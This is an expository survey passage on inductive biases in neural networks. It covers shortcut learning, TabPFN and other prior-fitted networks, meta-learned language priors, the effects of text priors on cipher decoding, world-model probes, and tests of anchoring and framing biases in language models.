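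For iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, the best average came at a milder setting of β = 0.9. Chang and colleagues suggest that these larger and more intricate photographs require more attention to detail. The results after a distribution shift are less clear than the averages. At β = 0.9, the smaller ResNet's score fell slightly on shifted photographs, from 27.4 to 27.0, and rose only on photographs of the original kind. The Vision Transformer's score on shifted photographs rose by about two points whether the researchers strengthened or weakened the preference. These results are therefore weak evidence about how much simplicity the task needs.

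### When unbalanced data help

The compression account predicts that a more reliable shortcut delays the switch to a robust rule. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports a case in which a more reliable shortcut made the robust rule easier to learn.

The researchers trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. It works for 3, 8, 15, 2 and 7 because the sum, 35, and the largest number, 15, are both odd. The researchers varied the share of training sequences for which the shortcut works, then tested the networks on 2,048 sequences for which it always fails. They counted a training run as a success if the network got all of these right at any recorded point.

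The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded. A *head* is a part of a transformer layer that computes its own attention weights.

| Training sequences for which the shortcut works | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the improvement in two-layer networks to *shortcut saturation*. Once a network confidently classifies the sequences for which the shortcut works, those sequences hardly change its weights, as the formula for cross-entropy in the previous section shows. The exceptions still produce large changes, which may push the network towards the true rule. In successful runs, the attention heads first concentrated on the largest number and later moved away from it. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer lets the network learn the true rule while keeping the shortcut, whereas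 in a single layer the two compete for the same weights.

At 90 percent, the gradient per sequence was about nine times as large for exceptions as for other sequences in the one-layer, one-head networks, and about 17 times as large in the two-layer, two-head ones. Exceptions were nine times rarer, so a ratio of nine would make the two groups' effects cancel. This fits the finding that the one-layer networks never left the shortcut. The higher ratio in the larger networks is harder to interpret, because Chou and Hoang measured it at the end of training, when most of those networks had already found the true rule. It could be a result of learning that rule instead of the cause, and they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

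Another possible explanation is that the shortcut lets the network learn an easier task first. At 50 percent, knowing whether the largest number is odd does not help predict the label, and a network may have to combine all five numbers before it gains any accuracy. At 90 percent, it can start by learning to tell odd from even in one number, which it also needs to do for the sum.

Both explanations fit a related experiment on the remainder after division by three, where the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. A shortcut that carries no information is right a third of the time. With such a shortcut, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 0 percent of runs. They succeeded in 93 percent when the shortcut was right only 15 percent of the time, and in 90 percent when it was right half the time. The shortcut helped when it carried some information, even if it was usually wrong.

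The benefit of a second layer is less consistent. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, two-layer networks succeeded in at most 27 percent of runs in any setting, while a one-layer network reached 50 percent. In an easier version of the odd-or-even task, with numbers from 0 to 10, two-layer networks with two heads succeeded in every run, even with balanced data. With stronger weight decay and a shortcut that worked 90 percent of the time, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks found the true rule, but 15 of them later went back to the shortcut.

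## Priors learned from earlier tasks and text

Teney and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, learned the shape of a network's units from data but still started every network with random weights. Designers can also learn the starting weights by training on many earlier tasks, so that the network is already biased towards certain patterns when it starts a new task. The choice of earlier tasks then determines the prior.

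### Training a network to predict like a Bayesian

Bayes' rule is easy to write down but often impossible to calculate, because it involves adding up over every hypothesis. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, replace the calculation with training. The designer writes a program that generates random tasks, and each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a task, such as a rule for labelling messages, and uses it to generate a small dataset.
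2. It hides the labels of some of the examples.
3. The network, a transformer, receives the other examples with their labels, plus one hidden example without its label, and outputs a probability for each possible label.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the true label.

After training, the weights stay fixed. To use the network, someone enters a real dataset together with a new case and reads off the prediction. If D is the labelled part of a dataset, x the hidden example, y its label and q_w the output of a network with weights w, training minimises

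$$\ell(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q_w(y \mid x, D)\big],$$

where the average runs over all the datasets that the program might generate.

The spam filter from the first section shows where the minimum lies. Suppose the program uses only the link rule and the stranger rule, draws the link rule eight times as often, and makes no labelling errors. The network sees the five training messages from the table and has to predict the label of a message with a link from a known sender. The five labels are the same under both rules, so the network must output the same probability q of spam whichever rule the program drew. The true label is "spam" in eight cases out of nine, and the average loss is

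$$-\tfrac{8}{9}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{9}\ln(1-q).$$

This is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.52 at q = 0.99. The minimum, 0.35, is at q = 8/9, the probability that Bayes' rule gives with prior odds of 8 to 1.

The same holds for any generating program. Let p(· | x, D) be the Bayesian prediction under the program's distribution. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$\ell(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\Big[\underbrace{H\big(p(\cdot \mid x,D)\big)}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x,D)\,\big\|\,q_w(\cdot \mid x,D)\big)}_{\text{distance from the Bayesian prediction}}\Big].$$

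The weights do not affect the first part. The second part is never negative and is zero only if the network's output equals the Bayesian prediction. A sufficiently flexible and well-trained network therefore makes the Bayesian prediction without anyone calculating a posterior probability. The designer only needs to be able to sample from the prior.

Müller and colleagues tested this on priors over smooth curves, for which the exact Bayesian prediction is known, and the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from it. For a more complicated prior with no exact solution, the network came closer to the right answer than standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster. *Universal priors* (2026) used a harder test, with priors under which even the exact Bayesian estimator makes sizeable errors, and the transformer still stayed close to that estimator.

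A network that accurately imitates a Bayesian learner also reproduces the errors caused by an unsuitable prior. In the first section, a prior centred on zero made estimates of a large value worse when there were few measurements, and a network trained on tasks from that prior would make the same errors. Bayes' rule would correct them as measurements accumulate, but the network will do so only if it has learned to handle larger datasets, because the training objective doesn't measure performance on datasets that the program never generates.

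### TabPFN and its successors

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, applied the method to tables, where methods based on decision trees had dominated for 20 years. Their network, TabPFN, trains on millions of artificial tables and then predicts a missing column in a real one. In classification, according to the abstract, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. This time excludes TabPFN's training, which its developers do once for all users.

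The artificial tables come from *structural causal models*, in which the program calculates each variable from some of the others and adds noise. For example, it might draw a random age, calculate a blood pressure from the age and a diagnosis from both, and keep some of these variables as columns. The prior is thus the assumption that tables come from chains of cause and effect.

Later versions use more varied artificial tables and accept larger real ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the developers' reported limits, which are not strict.

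| Version | Tasks used in training | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | causal models and random neural networks | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | causal models | 10,000 | 500 |
| Real-TabPFN (2025) | causal models, then real tables | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | more varied causal models | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | more varied causal models | 1,000,000 | 200 |

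Competitors include TabICLv2 and Google's TabFM, both cited in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026). Some designers have changed the prior itself. Mitra, for instance, trains on a mixture of causal models and decision trees.

No single prior is best for every dataset. According to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), TabPFN v2 had a 25 percent chance of being the most accurate method across more than 300 datasets. This is a good result for one method among many, but some other method did better about three times in four.

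TabPFN has more trouble with tables unlike the artificial ones it was trained on. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the first version was designed for numerical columns and did less well on categories such as occupation. *Beyond IID* (2026) cites work on TabPFN's limitations with gene-activity data, which have very many columns, and on adapting it to genetic data with excess zeros.

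The network can also fail when the distribution shifts within a task. In the basic training procedure, the hidden examples come from the same source as the labelled ones, so the network learns to make predictions for new cases that resemble those in the table. If a spurious feature predicts the label in the user's table, this training does not teach the network to discount it. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists uses that include detecting the risk of stillbirth and predicting the outcome of tuberculosis treatment. A network given a table from one hospital could make wrong predictions about patients at another, much as the pneumonia detectors in the fifth section failed at new hospitals. Designers could include such shifts in the artificial tasks, but they would have to guess which kinds to expect.

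### A prior over languages

Children learn grammar from far less text than neural networks usually need. A Bayesian model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi can learn many artificial languages from ten or fewer examples, but it is too slow for large amounts of English. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer such a model's prior to a neural network.

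The prior covers *formal languages*, sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One example is the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A program builds the rules from basic operations such as joining, choosing and repeating, and gives higher probability to rules that use fewer operations.

TabPFN's weights stay fixed when it processes a new table, but McCoy and Griffiths' network learns each new language by gradient descent. The earlier tasks determine only its starting weights, through a method called *model-agnostic meta-learning*. In each round, the researchers sample a language, copy the network, and train the copy on some strings from the language. They measure the copy's errors on other strings from that language, then adjust the original network's weights so that a copy trained in the same way would make fewer errors.

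McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 formal languages it had not been trained on. Its accuracy was close to the Bayesian model's at each amount of data, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples. McCoy and Griffiths's network learned a language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days.

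English is far outside the training distribution. The artificial languages had at most ten different words, while the English text, 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, had 17,096. The table shows *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between at each point, so lower is better.

| Units per layer | Share of the text used | Ordinary network | Network with learned starting weights |
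|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 1,024 | all | 19.75 | 19.67 |

The learned starting weights never did substantial harm, and they made almost no difference when the network was trained on all the text. They helped most where English resembles the artificial languages, such as in following repeated structures like "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". In one set of test sentences, the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the examples with this repetition (73.3 percent against 73.2). McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network needs a certain amount of English before it can adapt a preference learned from such different material.

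*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network acquired only a good starting point, not a prior. A prior gives a probability to every hypothesis and influences learning throughout, whereas starting weights are a single hypothesis, and once training begins, the error it reduces does not depend on where the weights started. In the settings that Well and colleagues examined, McCoy and Griffiths had limited training on a new language to between 6 and 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the error on new strings rose in many languages while the error on the training strings fell.

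One possible reply is that stopping training early turns the starting weights into a prior. In the second section, early stopping acted like a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, their starting value. If training starts from learned weights, early stopping pulls towards those instead. Well and colleagues answer that researchers have shown this equivalence only for linear regression under particular assumptions, and that nothing ensures the resulting prior matches the one McCoy and Griffiths wanted.

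They also criticise the measure of success, which covers only the 25 most common strings in a language. They tested the network on strings of n As followed by n Bs, and checked whether it predicted the end of each string in the right place.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Score on the 25 most common strings | Largest n with the end in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
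| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

Yang and Piantadosi's model learned the exact rule from 1,000 strings, so it is right for any n. The network extended the pattern well beyond its training strings but then made counting errors, and 10,000 times as much data did not help. Its results seem to reflect an imperfect counter already present in the starting weights more than a preference for short rules.

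Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, reached a similar conclusion from different experiments. They found that meta-learning gives a network useful mechanisms such as counters. Training on a single formal language could help as much as training on 5,000 if learning that language required such a mechanism. The starting weights are an inductive bias because they affect which patterns the network learns from few examples, but the evidence that they encode the intended prior is weak.

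### Text as a source of priors

Pretraining on text resembles Müller and colleagues' method, since the best possible prediction of the next word is again the true conditional probability under the training distribution. But that distribution reflects what people happen to write rather than a prior someone designed, and it includes patterns that are irrelevant or harmful for some uses.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that the priors language models learn from text would affect even tasks with one definite answer. They expected models to do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, when the task is rare, and, to a lesser degree, when the input is unlikely.

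A *shift cipher*, which moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, is a good test of the effect of learned priors. A shift of 13, for example, turns "cat" into "png". Decoding requires no guesswork, so a perfect decoder would not need a prior. But a language model makes errors, so in effect it has only noisy evidence about the answer. Suppose this evidence favours the right answer over a similar wrong one by 100 to 1. If the two are equally common in text, Bayes' rule gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent. If the wrong one is 1,000 times as common, the odds become 1 to 10 and the right answer's probability falls to 9 percent.

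GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely sequence of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was an early model trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better overall, but its performance still depended on how likely the answer was. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. It also produced more intermediate text for unlikely answers on all four tasks they tried.

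The effect of task rarity had shrunk further in o1, which scored 100 percent for forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent for using the second letters. But scores near 100 percent can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

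The o1 study appears to be the latest to vary the probability of the answer directly, and models have improved greatly since. Later studies offer only indirect evidence. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models including o1 made many errors on names when decoding more complicated ciphers. Names are often hard to predict from context, but they may be difficult for other reasons too. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that recent models still fail at simple exact tasks when the input is long enough. The two models it tested on copying were perfect up to a few hundred items and then made errors. Reasoning did not improve the typical model's ability to count.

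A prior can influence an answer only where the model is unreliable. These studies show that such cases still exist in 2026, but not that the errors in them favour likely text. The newest models may make too few errors on short ciphers for anyone to detect this effect. McCoy and colleagues suggest having models run code for such tasks, which would stop probability from influencing the calculation itself.

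Researchers can also measure a model's preference by giving it evidence that favours no answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which a small language model has to name the shift used to encode random letters. Random letters fit all 26 shifts equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

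It is hard to tell whether a network has learned the laws behind its training data, because it may predict the data accurately in some other way. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, start from the no-free-lunch theorem. If every learner does better on some functions than on others, the functions a network tends to learn from a few examples reveal its inductive bias. They therefore train the same pretrained network on many small artificial datasets and compare the rules it learns.

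Their simplest case is a marker that moves left or right along a row of five positions. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it at position 2. The researchers assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences, and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with new random labels. A network that keeps track of the position should always give these two sequences the same label. If φ(x) is the true state after the sequence x, and f̂ is the function that the network learns from one dataset, the probe measures

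$$\text{respecting state: } P\big(\hat f(x) = \hat f(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$
$$\text{distinguishing state: } P\big(\hat f(x) \ne \hat f(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big).$$

Both measures are needed because a network that always gives the same answer would score perfectly on the first. The researchers also applied the probe to networks trained on moves from Othello, a board game whose state is the position of all the pieces. In the table, a perfect score is 1, and an uninformative model would score 0. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

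| Network | Row: respecting | Row: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The pretrained networks' preferred next moves were legal every time on the row and about 90 percent of the time in Othello. Yet pretraining on Othello did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which is understandable because pretraining rewarded them only for predicting the next move. Networks that scored better on the probe more easily learned new tasks about the board,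 such as judging which colour has more pieces.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions, which it did almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on 100 artificial datasets in which the label was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

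They also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, which is proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

for two masses at a distance r. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit the predicted forces returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of these formulas was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula every time.

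Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used separate rules for separate tasks. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it had not learned Newton's law, because a formula search will return an arbitrary formula if the predictions follow no simple law. The comparison model also had an advantage. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The paths therefore contain little information about the planet's mass, which may partly explain the poor predictions. This objection does not apply to Othello, where the moves completely determine the board.

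Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn from data which intervals are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, which would make distances hard to calculate. They trained their own transformers on ordinary coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up from one prediction to the next.

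These networks still did not learn Newton's law when they could use 100 earlier positions. They seemed to fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. Newton's law needs only the last two positions, so Liu and colleagues restricted the networks to those two. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear formula could recover from the networks' internal numbers.

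| Earlier positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The experiment shows that a transformer can represent the force if its designer makes the right assumptions, but not that such a network would apply the force to new tasks, which is what Vafa and colleagues' probe measures. Liu and colleagues' orbits were also simpler, because the sun's mass was fixed and the force depended only on the planet's position. The networks that fitted ellipses predicted future positions more accurately than those restricted to two positions, so training for accurate predictions alone would favour Kepler's method over Newton's.

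## Anchoring, framing and other decision biases in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human cognitive biases along with grammar and facts. Researchers look for these biases with experiments adapted from psychology. In *anchoring*, an estimate moves towards a number just mentioned. In *framing*, a choice depends on which of two equivalent descriptions a person hears, such as a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent mortality rate.

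### Measuring a shift

A typical test uses two prompts that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. In one example, the control prompt has a model play a marketing manager and choose what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service package, from eleven options between 0 and 100 percent. The treatment prompt adds a question before the choice about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent.

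Any of the eleven options could be reasonable, so a single answer cannot reveal a bias. Researchers instead measure how far the answers move between the two prompts. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asks for several answers to each prompt and calculates

$$s = k\cdot\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}.$$

Here μ_C and μ_T are the average option numbers chosen under the control and treatment prompts, and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model's choices shift in the same direction as people's usually do. If a high anchor moves the average choice from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10 = 0.2.

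Scores of 0.3 on one test and −0.3 on another average to zero, even though the irrelevant feature changed the answer both times. Researchers therefore also average the absolute values of the scores, which gives 0.3 here, but random variation between answers no longer cancels out in this average.

### Thirty biases in twenty models

The marketing example comes from a benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) present in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. From a list of 188 human biases, they chose 30 that management publications often discuss and that they could test in a language model. For each bias they wrote a pair of prompts with gaps. OpenAI's GPT-4o filled the gaps to suit 200 management scenarios, producing five versions for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 tests in total. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with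 flaws that could affect the result.

They then tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Most biases ran in the same direction as in humans. The average score was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, but anchoring scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.67 across models. Two biases ran strongly the other way. People tend to stick with the current state of affairs, and investors tend to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost, but the models preferred change in both kinds of test. Larger or more capable models were not clearly less biased.

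Malberg and colleagues usually divide the shift by the larger of the two answers, so their scores are not comparable with Kraishan's. On a 7-point scale, a move from 1 to 3 scores 0.67 and a move from 5 to 7 scores 0.29, while Kraishan's formula gives 0.33 for both. Malberg and colleagues' unsigned scores can also be high without a consistent bias. The models averaged 0.36, but a program that chose options at random scored 0.54, because two random answers usually differ. The random program's signed scores averaged about zero.

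In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios by hand and collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models. Answers matched the bias being tested in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how often a model without the bias would give the same answers.

### Pretraining or instruction data

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on *instruction data*, which pair requests with suitable responses. A bias could come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these sources by swapping instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, and ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds,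 which change details such as the order of the examples.

They scored every resulting model on 32 biases, including the 30 from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, so that a list of 32 numbers described each model. They then asked whether the lists were more alike for models with the same pretraining or for models with the same instruction data. One measure of this is the *silhouette score*. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group, its score is

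$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

An average near 1 means that the groups are clearly separate, and an average near 0 means that they overlap.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But even the score of 0.104 is low. Models with different pretraining were only about 12 percent further apart than models with the same pretraining, and much of the variation therefore has some other source.

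Randomness in fine-tuning can change how strong a model's biases are. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Bias scores averaged over three seeds had correlations of only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the scores of the original fine-tuned models. A score from a single training run may therefore be a poor predictor of the score from another run of the same recipe.

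The experiment also cannot show that the pretraining text causes the biases, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in text. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices may have weakened the influence of the instruction data, although the Llama 2 and Mistral versions were fully fine-tuned. Many current models are also trained further with human ratings or automatic rewards, which this experiment did not vary.

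### Believable conclusions

Itzhak and colleagues also measured *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument partly by how believable its conclusion is. It is a *content effect*, an influence of subject matter on a task that depends only on logical form. Consider the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow. Replacing "flowers" with "dogs" keeps the form, but few people would accept the resulting argument.

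The table shows the scores for each model before and after its original fine-tuning. Positive scores are in the human direction.

| Arguments | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Invalid | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The bias was almost absent before fine-tuning. Yet after the swap, most versions of OLMo kept a negative score on valid arguments and most versions of T5 kept a positive one, whichever instruction data they had. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. But the pretrained models may not yet have been able to do the task, and a model that answers almost at random scores near zero whatever its tendencies. Earlier work by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues did find content effects in pretrained models.

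A content effect could arise from a sensible prior. Suppose that half of the arguments in ordinary text are valid, and that 80 percent of the valid ones but only 40 percent of the invalid ones have believable conclusions. A believable conclusion then raises the probability that an argument is valid from 50 to 67 percent. This helps a reader who cannot follow the argument, but it adds nothing for a reader who can, because the logical form already determines whether the argument is valid. The same was true of the shift ciphers in the previous section.

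### Whether more reasoning helps

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can correct. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they might be less biased. Kraishan tested this with 30 of Malberg and colleagues' scenarios, five for each of six biases, and seven models based on Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. The experiment collected ten answers per prompt in each setting, using 12,350 model calls in total.

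Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning, where a token is a word or part of a word. The limits worked only for Claude Haiku 4.5, which used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher settings. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's reasoning version often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Their reasoning could not be switched off, so Kraishan compared them with related models that do not reason. The analysis used the number of tokens each model actually produced.

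Reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the shifts. The shifts were 0.031 larger on average in the reasoning models, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). Within each model, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce them either, though even the longest reasoning averaged only about 3,400 tokens.

The signed scores were more surprising. The p-values in the table take account of the six separate tests.

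| Bias | Usual human tendency | Average score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | move towards a number just mentioned | 0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | respond to equivalent wordings differently | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | weigh losses more than equal gains | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation | favour evidence for an existing belief | −0.139 | .227 |
| Escalation | keep investing because of past investment | −0.070 | .197 |
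| Availability | judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 | .256 |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation had negative averages in all seven models, but with five scenarios per bias, only the framing result is statistically reliable.

Framing and loss aversion scored clearly positive in Malberg and colleagues' tests, from which Kraishan took the scenarios. Kraishan suggests that newer models may have overcorrected after training that rewards rational-looking answers. For instance, a model that maximises expected value would show no loss aversion. The small sample of scenarios may also have contributed.

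Another possible explanation is that the two studies score answers differently. Malberg and colleagues usually subtract the second answer from the first, which is generally the control. Kraishan subtracts the control from the treatment, but describes applying the benchmark's direction settings (k) as specified. Unless Kraishan also reversed k, the same behaviour would receive opposite signs in the two studies. The sign for anchoring might not reverse, because the benchmark's general formula can measure how far each answer lies from a reference point such as the anchor. Scoring one set of answers with both formulas would show whether the signs were reversed. The comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models is less vulnerable to this problem, because it uses the sizes of the shifts without their signs.

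### Anchoring in a negotiation

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They had pairs of language models negotiate the prices of 161 products from online advertisements. In one condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. In another, they also told the buyer that the seller would do this.

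They measured the result by the buyer's *utility*, which is 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 at the buyer's maximum acceptable price. They set this maximum 70 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. For one apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, so the maximum was $2,244. In an ordinary negotiation, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two settled on $2,150, a utility of 0.13. When the seller opened at $2,750, the two settled on $2,450, a utility of −0.29.

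The table shows the average fall in utility compared with ordinary negotiations. Both o1 and QwQ are reasoning models, and QwQ is based on Qwen2.5.

| Buyer | Seller opens high | Seller opens high and buyer knows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. For o1, this was true only when it was told about the seller's tactic; otherwise, it lost about as much as GPT-4o. QwQ did better than Qwen2.5 in both conditions.

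The buyers' ratings would not have revealed the problem. In 32 of the 50 negotiations the researchers examined, GPT-4o as the buyer gave higher satisfaction ratings when the seller opened high, even though the price was higher. The researchers suggest that talking the seller down from a high opening price looks like a success to the buyer.

Takenami and colleagues' experiment differs from Kraishan's in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Takenami and colleagues set o1 to its highest reasoning effort, while GPT-5.1 produced only about 117 tokens in Kraishan's tests. They also compared different models, whose training may differ in more than reasoning, whereas Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off in the same Claude and GPT models. Kraishan's main comparison pooled six biases and had only five scenarios for detecting a change in anchoring.

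The two experiments also measure different things. An opening price is part of the negotiation, and it can affect the outcome without distorting anyone's judgment. A buyer who always offers to meet the seller halfway will pay more if the seller starts higher. Reasoning models may resist high opening prices because they bargain better, a skill that would not help them ignore an irrelevant number in a one-off decision.

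Evidence from simple factual questions does not settle whether reasoning reduces anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) found clear anchoring on 22 percent of questions for Qwen3 and 25 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both with reasoning, and on 27 percent for GPT-4o. The reasoning models had the lowest rates of the eleven tested, but the difference from GPT-4o is small and may come from other features of the models.

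### Attempts at correction

Kraishan also tried telling models to restate every number in the prompt before they answered. The average anchoring score fell by 0.015, or less than a tenth. It fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057).

Prompts that warn a model about a bias can reduce one kind of bias and worsen another. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Without a warning, the models chose the first option in a list 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent by chance. The warnings made their choices depend much less on position, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent on judgment biases, which include anchoring.

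Huang, Zhang and colleagues then used *activation steering*, which changes the numbers inside a network while it processes a prompt. They wrote pairs of prompts that encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. One version said that similar past cases are often a reliable guide to the future, for example, and the other said that they are not. The average difference between the network's internal numbers for the two versions gives a direction v. During use, the researchers subtracted a multiple of v from the internal numbers h at a chosen layer:

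$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

With the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. The researchers chose those settings from 93 combinations of layer and strength, using 100 test prompts for each family of biases. Choosing the best of so many combinations can make the improvement look larger than it would be on new prompts.

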